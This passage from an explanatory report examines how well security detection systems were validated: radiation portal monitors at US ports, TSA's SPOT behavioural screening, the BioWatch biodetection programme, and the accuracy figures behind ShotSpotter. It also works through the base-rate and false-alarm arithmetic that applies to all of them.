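Supporting that claim would have taken 59 straight successes, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. With one miss, it would have taken 93 runs. The test is also hard to pass. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would get through 59 runs without a miss only about one time in 20, and one with a rate of 99 percent only slightly more than half the time. A company that wants to demonstrate 95 percent therefore needs either a much better monitor or a much longer test that allows some misses. Even in Phase 1, only the longest tests had enough runs to support that figure. The rehearsals would still have been a problem, because more runs make an estimate more precise but don't remove bias from the test.

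When a monitor succeeds on some runs and fails on others, its true success rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. The Phase 3 report stated that one ASP had identified a type of material 50 percent of the time. According to GAO, the data supported only a range of about 15 to 85 percent. Four successes in eight runs, for example, would give about that range. Another ASP scored 34 percent on the same type of material, with a range of about 10 to 65 percent. The two ranges overlap so much that the scores cannot show which monitor was better. The office had also grouped its results into medical, industrial and nuclear materials, so a single percentage could combine sources that an ASP identified easily with others it usually missed.

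The Phase 3 report repeatedly called the three companies' ASPs "statistically indistinguishable", and its summary described their performance as "equal". In a small test these descriptions mean different things, because failing to find a difference between two monitors after a few runs is only weak evidence that they perform equally.

The office also wrote that the handheld devices performed poorly compared with the ASPs. For one type of material, an ASP was right about 50 percent of the time and the handheld devices about 10 percent. No Phase 3 test had more than ten runs. Suppose the ASP succeeded in five of ten runs and the handheld device in one of ten. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. Judging from the ranges on the office's graphs, GAO thought the difference might not be statistically significant for three of the five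 types of material. This was a rough judgement, since two ranges can overlap even when a direct test would find a significant difference. The office had not reported any direct tests.

Some of the report's claims went beyond what its test conditions and sample size could support. In the summary, the office wrote that the ASPs' detection limits were equal to or better than those of the plastic monitors, but it had used only one source material for that comparison. In other tests, the plastic monitors apparently detected some materials better. Moving the source to another part of the container also changed how the two compared. The office wrote that the ASPs could identify sources behind "almost all but the thickest shielding" it had tested, but did not mention that its own test plan classed all the shielding as light.

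In August 2008 the department replied that it had disclosed the small samples near the beginning of the report, and that repeating the caveat would have been "unnecessary and tedious". It said it had deliberately chosen to test many configurations instead of repeating a few, and that ignoring the results would have exposed it to accusations of "cherry-picking". The design was a sensible way to look for software faults, and the department was right that decision-makers should not discard data. But writing "50 percent (15 to 85)" would not have been tedious, and the ranges were already on the report's graphs. GAO accepted that the Secretary should consider all the results, but argued that they should not all carry the same weight. The department had also called the ASP campaign the most comprehensive ever conducted on radiation detection equipment. GAO replied that the amount of testing was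 not the issue.

### Better tests and an easy standard

The office corrected the worst of these problems in its next round of tests, which began in 2008. Under the new test plan, contractors did not help run the performance tests in Nevada, and officials told GAO that they had not rehearsed with the threat objects. Customs officers operated the handheld devices and followed their standard procedure as closely as the conditions allowed. They could not consult the agency's scientists during the test, so the office counted a request for help as a correct outcome when a real threat was present. The office also ran each scenario enough times to detect fairly large differences between the ASPs and the existing system.

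Other parts of the department also had more power over the program. The customs agency made the final decision on how serious each fault was. An ASP with a fault rated critical or severe could not move on to the next stage. The department's Science and Technology Directorate was to run an operational test at a seaport at the end.

GAO considered the 2008 performance tests credible within the limited range of scenarios that the office had tried. For example, the office tested shielding and masking separately, although a smuggler might well use both together. It also tested weapons-grade plutonium but not reactor-grade plutonium, whose different composition could change the result.

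A committee of the National Academies criticised the same tests more strongly. Its interim report, the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals for Screening Cargo* (2009), recommended ways to make the evaluation more rigorous. The committee updated its findings in a letter to the Secretary, *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011). According to GAO's summary of the final report, shortcomings in the 2008 tests made it hard to draw conclusions about how ASPs were likely to perform. The committee also found that the office's new draft cost-benefit analysis needed substantial improvement.

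The tests could only show whether ASPs met the department's standard, and Congress had not defined a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The detection office, the customs agency and the department's management directorate wrote the criteria themselves in July 2008. For primary inspection, ASPs had to:

- detect nuclear material at least as well as the plastic monitors when no natural radioactive material was present, and do better on highly enriched uranium;
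- improve on the whole existing system when natural radioactive material was present as well;
- detect medical and industrial sources at least as well as the plastic monitors;
- send at least 80 percent fewer trucks to secondary inspection when the only radiation came from natural material.

For secondary inspection, their error rate in identifying nuclear material had to be at most half that of the handheld devices, and they had to clear trucks faster on average.

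The requirement to reduce unnecessary inspections was demanding. Customs officials reported up to about 600 innocent alarms a day at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and an 80 percent cut would leave about 120. The requirement for highly enriched uranium was much weaker, because any improvement would do. The criteria also compared the monitors at the plastic monitors' operating thresholds, which followed Department of Energy guidance. Department officials told GAO that they had based the guidance on what plastic monitors could detect, which for some nuclear materials meant only lightly shielded samples. They had not studied how much shielding a smuggler could realistically use. An ASP could therefore meet the uranium requirement by doing slightly better than the old monitors against a smuggler who had taken few precautions.

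In the preliminary results, ASPs outperformed the plastic monitors when the shielding was close to the level in the guidance. Both systems detected the material frequently with slightly less shielding, and both had difficulty detecting it with somewhat more. The office did not test moderate or heavy shielding because neither system could have detected the material through it. The ASPs' advantage in detecting these materials was therefore limited to a narrow range of shielding, which a smuggler could exceed by adding a little more.

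The department had also not finished improving the plastic monitors with energy windowing, a software technique that makes them more sensitive to nuclear material. Customs officials had repeatedly urged the detection office to pursue it. The department replied that, in its experts' judgement, the monitors already had most of the technique's benefit. GAO conceded that this might be true but noted that the claim rested on judgement rather than testing. GAO estimated that an ASP would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, including installation, against about $308,000 for a plastic monitor, so even a small improvement to the plastic monitors might have made them the better purchase.

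GAO and the office also disagreed about simulation. In 2007 GAO warned that "injection studies", which add the signature of a threat to recordings of real cargo, were no substitute for tests with real material. By 2009 it was urging the office to complete these studies before certification, because they could cover many more types of cargo than the Nevada tests. The two positions are consistent if simulation supplements physical tests instead of replacing them. The office had about 7,000 usable cargo recordings but decided that certification did not require the studies.

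### Three attempts at working ports

The customs agency tried ASPs three times at two land crossings and two seaports. It suspended the first trial in February 2009, after about two weeks, because the new monitors were sending more trucks to secondary inspection than the old ones. The department expected routine adjustments to solve the problem. According to GAO, the eventual solution was to revise the software so that it took more radiation to trigger an alarm.

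In the second trial, in July and August 2009, ASPs cut the number of trucks sent to secondary inspection by about 69 percent, a large improvement but short of the required 80 percent. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, the shortfall could mean about 66 extra inspections on a busy day. Most of the remaining alarms falsely indicated nuclear material that could be used in a weapon, so officers had to take extra security precautions and search the cargo thoroughly. One ASP also shut down without alerting the officer. Without the old monitors running alongside it, trucks would have entered the country unscanned while the officer believed the ASP had checked them.

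The office responded to the false alarms by making the ASPs less sensitive to certain nuclear materials. It then used a contractor's software to replay earlier recordings, and concluded that the modified ASPs would still detect these materials better than the plastic monitors. But GAO told Congress in November 2009 that the office did not plan to retest the modified ASPs in Nevada on real material. The 2008 detection results therefore no longer described the version the office wanted to install.

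In February 2010 the office gave up on primary inspection and proposed to use ASPs only in secondary inspection, at a cost of about $350 million. Its acting director wrote that the ASPs had met the criteria for that role by wide margins. But in the third trial, that autumn, they failed 6 of the 10 criteria that the customs agency had set for working at a port. Some failed to start in the morning or stay on for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with them at certain times. They also gave so many false warnings of masked nuclear material that traffic backed up and officers had to interrupt the test. The Nevada test results could not have predicted most of these faults.

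The Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress in October 2011 that she was cancelling the program. The evidence from the ports supported her decision, but one of the main reasons for it was poorly documented. The program's governing board had concluded that ASPs were unsuitable for secondary inspection because trucks had to average 2 miles per hour through them, and customs officials said they could not control the speed that closely. When GAO asked for the data behind this conclusion, the office had none. Its acting director later testified that trucks could be held to 2 miles per hour at state weigh stations. An unmeasured number had also helped to justify the program.

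The office did not intend to review what had gone wrong until the department's management ordered it to. The resulting November 2012 report lists 32 lessons. One is that a program should advance when it has met the criteria for its current phase, not when the schedule says it is due to. Another is that managers should not believe in a program so strongly that they overlook early signs of trouble. The report was the only such review of a cancelled program that the department's acquisition officials could show GAO. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Recommends Actions to Potentially Save Billions in Future DHS Research* (2013), two members of Congress called on the department to require these reviews.

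### What the certification requirement prevented

Without the certification requirement, the office could have started buying ASPs in large numbers years before their first full port trial. It had planned to buy the first 104 in fiscal 2007 for $80.2 million, and it already had contracts in place for up to $1.2 billion. The requirement prevented full-scale procurement through the 2007 rehearsals, the disputed Phase 3 report and all three port trials. The Secretary never certified the monitors, so the planned purchase of $2 billion to $3 billion did not happen.

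The money saved by the requirement is harder to estimate. Even without it, the customs agency might have refused to accept the monitors or stopped installing them once the faults appeared. By 2009 the department also planned to start with a few low-impact sites, which would have limited the damage. But officials told GAO that the Secretary could certify ASPs based on preliminary reports if the results were favourable, and the law would then have let the office go straight to full deployment. Much of the protection came from the stricter tests and the customs agency's power to stop a trial, neither of which the law had specified.

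The requirement also had drawbacks and gaps. It did not stop the office from spending money on development or buying monitors for tests. The department set both the standard and the original deadline, and the office cited that deadline when it turned down better masking materials. After the cancellation, the plastic monitors stayed in the inspection lanes. Five of the ASPs went to truck weigh stations in five states, where the office planned to use them to collect data on passing cargo.

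## Judging systems put into use before they were validated

Congress kept the new radiation monitors out of routine use at US ports until the Department of Homeland Security could certify them. Two of the department's other programs went nationwide before anyone had established how well they worked. One had airport officers look for behavioural signs of ill intent, and the other used air samplers in cities to monitor for a biological attack.

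Using a system every day proves that staff can operate it and that the airport or city can tolerate it. But level 9 on the readiness scale requires "successful mission operations", and a detector of rare threats may run for years without being exposed to one. Its operators can easily come to treat those years of service as proof that it can detect them.

### How SPOT grew

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, ran a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Two officers watched the security queue and chatted briefly with passengers. They gave each passenger points for any of 94 listed signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger who reached a set number of points went to referral screening, a search and informal interview that took 13 minutes on average. If the total reached a higher threshold, or the officers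 found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

TSA tried SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reports that TSA designed this pilot to test whether airports could run the program, not whether it identified dangerous people. TSA nevertheless deployed SPOT at 42 airports in fiscal 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) reports that the number of officers grew almost fifteen-fold between March 2007 and July 2009. By fiscal 2012, about 3,000 officers worked at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million. That total did not appear on any one budget line because TSA paid for SPOT from three accounts.

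TSA said SPOT was derived from programs that others, particularly the Israeli airline El Al, had used successfully. It also told GAO that nobody had ever rigorously validated a large-scale behavioural screening program. If so, El Al's example showed that an airline had adopted the method and was satisfied with it, but not how many attackers the method would catch. The National Research Council had concluded in 2008 that scientists did not agree whether such techniques were ready for use against terrorism.

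### The comparison with random selection

In 2007 the department's Science and Technology Directorate hired a contractor to validate SPOT. The main test ran at 43 airports from December 2009 to October 2010. Officers screened 23,265 passengers they had picked using SPOT and 71,589 they were supposed to pick at random. The contractor counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if police arrested them. In the study, published in April 2011, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

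A large multiple of a very small number can still be small. At 49 airports in fiscal 2011 and 2012, officers sent passengers to referral screening about 61,000 times and called the police about 8,700 times. The police made 365 arrests, equal to about 0.6 percent of the referrals. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency, none of which amounts to a plan to attack an aircraft. In 2008 the JASON group, which advises the US government on science, had criticised studies that treated success in catching smugglers or people with warrants as success in catching terrorists.

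GAO also found several faults in the design of the comparison:

- **Timing.** The study began with 24 airports. More than seven months later TSA added 18, because it had too few randomly chosen passengers. As a result, 61 percent of the random sample came from July to September 2010, but only 33 percent of the SPOT sample. If summer travellers were less likely to have warrants or forged papers, the random group would have looked safer for reasons unrelated to SPOT.
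- **Blinding.** The officers who searched passengers knew how they had selected each one. They might have searched the random group less carefully because they expected to find nothing. The contractor trained them to treat both groups alike but could not fully control what they did.
- **Points.** SPOT passengers began referral screening with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while random passengers began with few or none. Both groups had to reach the same total before officers called the police.

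The points had the greatest effect on the comparison of arrests. If referral took 6 points and a call to the police took 10, a SPOT passenger would need 4 more points for the police to be called, but a random passenger could need all 10. The police often discover a warrant only when they check someone's name, so the group that met the police more often would have more arrests even if the two groups were identical. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for reasons such as warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct, while every arrest in the random group involved fraudulent documents or prohibited or illegal items. GAO concluded that SPOT's advantage in arrests might be "considerably inflated".

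Some airports also did not select the random group at random. At one airport, officers called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger. Local officials elsewhere excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. Some of these passengers were probably low-risk, so excluding them may have made the random group look more dangerous and SPOT's advantage look smaller. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months.

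SPOT may still have beaten random selection at finding people with something to hide, since someone carrying a forged passport has a reason to be nervous. GAO called the results inconclusive. A committee of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals had warned that the results "could be easily misinterpreted". The committee met for one day to review the methods and did not see the data or the final report.

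TSA later used the study as evidence of effectiveness in a December 2012 analysis of the program's return on investment. In a second analysis that month, it assumed the officers were effective and proposed adding the equivalent of 584 full-time officers at smaller airports, for about $42 million a year.

### Whether the signs indicate anything

Even a perfect comparison would not have shown whether behaviour reveals an intention to attack. GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection from the previous 60 years. Overall, people could tell lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. One review found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Another found that liars move their hands and feet less in experiments, although people widely believe they move them more.

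The 54 percent figure suggests that the signal officers were looking for is weak, but it is not an estimate of SPOT's error rate. If officers had been wrong about 46 percent of harmless passengers, they would have sent nearly half the queue to be searched, and their threshold was far stricter than that.

In a small 2010 study of a similar program in another country, passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the difference came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

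SPOT officers differed widely in how they applied the signs. Some made no referrals in two years, while others made up to 26 per 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined. TSA suggested that airports differed in their passengers and in how readily the police responded, but could not supply comparable data to test this. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

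TSA later cut the list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO reported in July 2017 that only 3 of the sources contained valid evidence, meaning original research that met generally accepted standards. Those three supported 8 of the signs, leaving 28 without valid evidence. After a decade of nationwide use, TSA still could not show that those 28 signs worked, though this does not prove that they were useless.

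### The department's defence

In 2013 GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until TSA had valid evidence. The department disagreed, arguing that the published research did not reflect airport conditions and that it had favourable studies of its own it could not publish for security reasons. The first objection is reasonable, because a volunteer who lies in a laboratory risks very little. GAO answered that the reviews included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that it had read a classified literature review and other studies the department supplied.

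The department also said that SPOT looked for simple emotions such as fear and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. TSA's strategic plan, however, gave its purpose as "finding individuals with the intent to do harm". Detecting fear is easier, but many passengers fear flying or missing their flight, so it is useful only if attackers can be told apart from other frightened passengers.

The department's argument for keeping the funding was layered security. The officers worked alongside document checks, metal detectors and X-ray machines, and removing one layer might harm the others. Layers do add up. If the other layers miss a share *m* of attackers, and behaviour officers independently stop a share *d* of those, the share that gets through is

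*m* × (1 − *d*)

The value of the layer therefore depends on *d*, which nobody had measured. A rough calculation shows how small *d* could have been. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at the 176 SPOT airports in fiscal 2011 and 2012. Even if the 49 airports in GAO's analysis handled only a tenth of them, officers there would have referred fewer than one passenger in 2,000. If the signs had no connection with intent, an attacker would have faced the same odds of being referred. GAO noted that TSA had no measures for comparing behaviour officers with other kinds of screening, and that TSA had withdrawn ineffective equipment from airports before.

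According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), Congress used the 2015 appropriations act to withhold $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency reported its evidence for behaviour detection. TSA ended the standalone program in fiscal 2017 and moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint work. TSA officials said that GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for reducing the number of behaviour officers.

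### Why nobody could state BioWatch's detection rate

The department started BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in 2001, killing five of them. Collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Staff take the filters to a laboratory, where technicians use polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA, to look for particular germs. A result takes 12 to 36 hours. That could still be useful, because many of those exposed in an anthrax attack may not become critically ill for up to two days.

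The National Academies found in 2011 that the Department of Homeland Security had deployed BioWatch too quickly to test it sufficiently. Officials told GAO that the system could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one causing 10,000 casualties. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) explains why the officials could not support this claim. BioWatch then cost nearly $87 million a year.

Engineers cannot directly test a device against a goal stated as a number of casualties. Someone first has to work out how much of each germ would cause that many casualties, how the wind would spread it, how much would reach a collector, and how much a filter must hold for the laboratory to find it. Performance requirements set targets based on these answers, such as detecting a certain amount of a germ with a given probability. The department had commissioned several tests but set no such requirements,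 so it could not tell whether a result was good enough.

The probabilities at each step also multiply. If enough material reached a collector in 70 percent of attacks, and the laboratory then found it 90 percent of the time, the system would detect 63 percent of attacks. Even a perfect laboratory would miss the 30 percent of attacks in which too little material reached a collector, for example because the collectors were in the wrong places.

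The department also lacked realistic tests. It could not release live anthrax in a city, so it used sealed chambers and simulated agents, which may behave differently from a weapon drifting between buildings. It filled the gap with computer models of attacks but had never combined them with the test results. None of the models was designed to use those results to assess the whole system against the 10,000-casualty goal. GAO recommended that the department establish what BioWatch could do before paying for upgrades, and the department generally agreed.

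### Two attempts at a replacement

For years the department put much of its effort into a successor called Generation-3. Each device was to collect air, analyse it and report the result automatically in under six hours. Federal News Network reported that the estimated cost rose from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion and that the technology was still too immature to deploy in 2014. The department cancelled the purchase that April, after spending $61 million, because it had concluded that the advantages of automation did not justify the cost of a complete change.

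After the replacement was cancelled, Chris Cummiskey, a senior department official, told a House subcommittee that the existing system "is successfully monitoring" for selected germs, according to AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association. He was right if he meant that the collectors were running and the laboratories were testing filters. But a legislator could easily have understood him to mean that the system would detect an attack, and the department had not established that it would. Chris Currie of GAO told Congress that the cancellation raised new questions about the current system's performance.

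The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was to combine software with sensors that monitor the air continuously. Defense Daily reports that the goal was to produce a result within four to nine hours. Program officials forecast in Defense Daily's *At Least FY '25 Before Next-Generation Biodetection System Fielded, DHS Says* that the system would not be ready before fiscal 2025.

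According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), the main technical difficulty is that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a signal in the same range as a biological weapon. Officials hoped to filter out these false alarms with anomaly detection, in which machine-learning software learns the normal background and flags departures from it. GAO replied that nobody had developed and used such algorithms for biological detection in a civilian city. Developers can collect data on a city's ordinary air to train the software, but they have no data from real attacks to test it on.

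Local health officials, who would have to act on the alarms, also testified that the military technologies under consideration were outdated and prone to false alarms, as reported in Defense Daily's *Local Health Officials Share Concerns With New DHS Biodetection Plans*. GAO recommended readiness assessments of every critical technology, including how the whole system worked with the algorithm. It also found fault with the department's guide to such assessments. The department had revised the guide by May 2022, but GAO still listed the assessments of BD21 as an open recommendation. The department later paused the program to assess its capabilities, as reported in Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. It is unclear whether the department ever formally cancelled BD21.

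BioWatch was still running in 2026, using daily filters and PCR. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, which invites local agencies to apply for funding, lists performance measures that include the number of trainings, the proportion of time that monitoring is running, and how long the laboratory takes. It also lists proficiency tests, which can show whether staff do their own part correctly. None of the listed measures tracks the share of attacks that the whole system would detect, although the department said it would give applicants further measures later.

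DHS's summary of the previous year, *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, similarly reports round-the-clock operations in 32 metropolitan areas and more than 1,300 events, trainings and exercises. It adds that, according to studies, early warning with a rapid response "would save lives". That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how likely BioWatch is to give an early warning.

Responsibility for BioWatch has also become harder to follow. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that the office that ran it no longer exists and that the Department of Homeland Security has dispersed its staff, funding and functions. AFCEA reports that the White House's fiscal 2027 request would instead make CWMD a distinct office within the department's cybersecurity agency and keep funding BioWatch. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill,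 2027* (2026) lists no separate account for the office.

In September 2026 the department opened a prize contest for algorithms that detect and identify biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). Eight finalists advanced to the second stage in November (Newsroom America, 2026). In FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), Julie Brewer of the Science and Technology Directorate says that about 16 detection technologies are usually being tested in the New York subway. The boxes there are experiments, though a passenger who sees them might assume that they protect the station.

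### The arithmetic of rare threats

False alarms are a problem for both programs because the threats they look for are so rare. The frequency of a threat among everything screened is its base rate. Suppose that one passenger in a million is a threat, and that a detector flags 99 percent of threats and 1 percent of harmless passengers. Among a million passengers, it will on average raise 0.99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The general formula, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, is:

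share of alarms that are real = *bd* ÷ [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table keeps the base rate at one in a million and changes the detector.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per million screened | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 percent | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 0.01 percent | 100 | 1 in 100 |
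| 50 percent | 0.01 percent | 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 99 percent | 0.0001 percent | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the result, while perfect detection hardly changes it. The detector in the fourth row misses half of all threats but still does far better on this measure than the one in the first row.

One attacker per million people is also far too high an estimate for air travel. It would mean 1,300 attackers among the 1.3 billion people at SPOT airports in two years. If there had been ten attackers, a detector with the rates in the first row would have raised about 13 million false alarms to find them.

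Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem for biological sensors. A sensor that takes a reading every minute takes 525,600 a year. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 readings, it would give about 53 false alarms a year, or about one a week, and a city would have many sensors. This is why BD21 depended heavily on its algorithms.

A second, independent test can help. If a second detector with the same 99 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate checked every alarm from the first, about one in 100 of the remaining alarms would be real. A third test would raise the share to about half, and the three together would still catch 97 percent of threats. However, the tests must err for different reasons, because two sensors that both respond to pollen as if it were anthrax are little better than one.

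A system can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. If the follow-up is quick and harmless, thousands of false alarms may be acceptable to stop one bomb. A 13-minute search is a modest burden for one passenger, though a much larger one if officers single out people by appearance. Evacuating a subway station or giving medicine to a whole district is a far greater burden, so a biological detector needs a much lower false alarm rate than airport screening does.

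### What years without an attack can prove

Rare threats also make it hard to learn from experience. Suppose that a useless system would leave a 40 percent chance of a successful attack within ten years, and a good one a 5 percent chance. Ten quiet years would then have a probability of 60 percent with the useless system and 95 percent with the good one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the system is good at

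0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 percent

If attacks were rarer, with chances of 5 percent and 0.5 percent, the answer would be only 51 percent, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence.

Years without an attack are even weaker evidence that BioWatch works, because the system gives its warning after a biological agent is released, so those years did not test it. BioWatch might discourage attackers, as TSA hoped SPOT would, but deterrence depends on what attackers believe about a system, not on how well it detects attacks.

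Critics cannot conclude much from the lack of known catches either, because even excellent officers would have caught no attackers if none passed through a SPOT airport. TSA also could not be sure what its officers had found. By February 2013, air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely if ever learned the outcome.

Better evidence has to come from tests in which someone introduces a known threat without telling the operators. These tests have limits, since a role-player at a checkpoint does not feel what a suicide bomber feels, and a harmless powder differs from anthrax. But they would give both systems something to detect and let the agency measure how much they missed.

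## Checking accuracy claims for detection products on sale

Companies that sell detection products usually advertise a single accuracy figure rather than blind-test results. That figure can mean the share of real threats the product catches, the share of its alarms that are right, or the share of its decisions that no customer disputed. A product can score very differently on each measure.

### How ShotSpotter reaches 97 percent

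ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones that police departments use to detect gunfire. Its maker, SoundThinking, advertises "97% Accuracy" on its product page. When several sensors pick up a loud bang, software calculates where it came from and discards sounds that are clearly not shots. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound. The company aims to do this within 60 seconds.

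The figure of 97 percent is backed by audits that the company commissioned from a consulting firm. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) gives an accuracy of 97.63 percent for 2022, a year in which ShotSpotter sent out 270,367 alerts. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal of an advocacy group's criticisms, describes how the company's contracts calculate accuracy:

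accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) ÷ (alerts + false negatives)

An error enters SoundThinking's audited figures only if a police department reports it and the company's own review confirms it. The company writes that agencies normally report errors and do not confirm correct alerts. An alert therefore counts as correct if officers search a street, find nothing and send no report.

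The company's false positive rate has the same weakness. Edgeworth Economics put it at 0.36 percent for 2022, or about 970 alerts, but this is the share of alerts that customers successfully reported as false. A false alarm rate usually means the share of harmless bangs that trigger an alert.

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) checks whether customers who rarely report errors were inflating the result. In one version of the check, removing the 10 percent of customers who reported least lowers accuracy for 2019 only from 97.39 to 96.65 percent. But this compares customers only with one another, and even a diligent department may report few of its false alarms, because an officer who finds neither shell casings nor spent fireworks cannot prove that an alert was wrong.

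The advocacy group Campaign Zero also claimed that Chicago reported no false positives to the company for six months in 2021. SoundThinking rejected the group's criticism of the audits but did not address the claim about Chicago's reports. Chicago was then ShotSpotter's largest customer and received about 3,000 alerts a month.

### What the city auditors counted

Auditors in Chicago and New York started from the alerts and looked up what the police had found. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the 41,830 for which police recorded any outcome. The report's summary mixes the two calculations, giving 41,830 as the total but 9.1 percent as the share.

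The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers eight sampled months in 2022 and 2023. In each month, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of gunshot alerts as shootings. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

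New York's contract uses another formula. It divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the shootings that ShotSpotter missed or dismissed, so false alarms do not lower the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts for Manhattan and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78 percent against a target of 90. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90 percent, even if fireworks had triggered all of them. Nobody has shown that the company sent alerts to improve its score, but the New York City Comptroller later criticised the contract for giving the company an incentive to over-report.

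The table compares the results of all the formulas for June 2023. The audit does not include the number of missed shootings that month, so the table uses an assumed figure of 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's contract | 940 ÷ (940 + 20) | 98 percent |
| Company's formula, if police report none of the 47 unfounded alerts | 1 − 20 ÷ (940 + 20) | 98 percent |
| Company's formula, if police report all 47 | 1 − (47 + 20) ÷ (940 + 20) | 93 percent |
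| Auditors' confirmed share | 122 ÷ 940 | 13 percent |

The company and the contract include missed shootings in the denominator along with the alerts, and the auditors do not. But most of the gap comes from the 771 unsettled alerts, which count as successes in the first three rows but not in the fourth.

In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that a lack of evidence does not show that nobody fired a gun. Revolvers do not eject casings, some gunmen pick theirs up, victims and witnesses leave, and officers often cannot access private cameras at night. The company also supplied recordings from alerts that police had left unconfirmed, which it said contained obvious gunfire. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking goes further, arguing that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire.

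The company is right that the share of alerts confirmed is not an accuracy rate. If its recordings are what it says they are, some unconfirmed alerts were real, but examples chosen by the seller cannot show how many. Treating an alert as evidence of gunfire is circular when the question is whether alerts are reliable. In its letter, the company also accuses the comptroller of inventing a standard for confirmation, but the auditors used the police department's classifications.

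Between 13 and 95 percent of the alerts in June 2023 were real gunfire, depending on how many of the 771 unsettled alerts were gunfire. The police data cannot narrow this range. Even if the figure was 95 percent, 5 percent of alerts were false, more than ten times the rate in the company's audit. One month in one city may be unusual, but the difference suggests that many known false alarms are not counted in the company's statistics.

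A similar problem affects the company's claim that 80 to 90 percent of gunfire is not reported to 911. The company cites a Brookings Institution study, which found that only 12.4 percent of incidents in Washington led to a 911 call. The study used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents, so any false alerts would count as unreported shootings. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, or 27 percent, had no matching 911 call. That share is probably too low, because a 911 call was one of the ways to confirm a shooting.

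Those 33 shootings are also the audit's best argument for the system, since police might not have known of them otherwise. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor shots, but they also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm. A city could reasonably think this worthwhile, but it would need to know how many of the 771 alerts were real.

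A controlled trial could supply that number. Testers would fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without telling the company's reviewers which was which. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely ignored validation testing and error rate analysis. SoundThinking responded to a similar charge from Campaign Zero by citing the 97 percent figure from the Edgeworth audits, which rely on customers' complaints rather than known shots. The company also requires its reviewers to identify gunfire with 99 percent accuracy in training, but that tests only one part of the system.

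Chicago may get such a trial. Mayor Brandon Johnson shut off ShotSpotter in 2024, and in November 2026 more than 72 percent of voters backed a non-binding proposal to resume gunshot detection. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city now plans to let every shortlisted company, including SoundThinking, test a system. The council then voted 43 to 7 to demand a contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Johnson replied that the technology must be "proven effective—not simply marketed as such". If the pilot only counts alerts and what officers find afterwards, it will leave the same kinds of cases unsettled.

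### A weapons scanner at two settings

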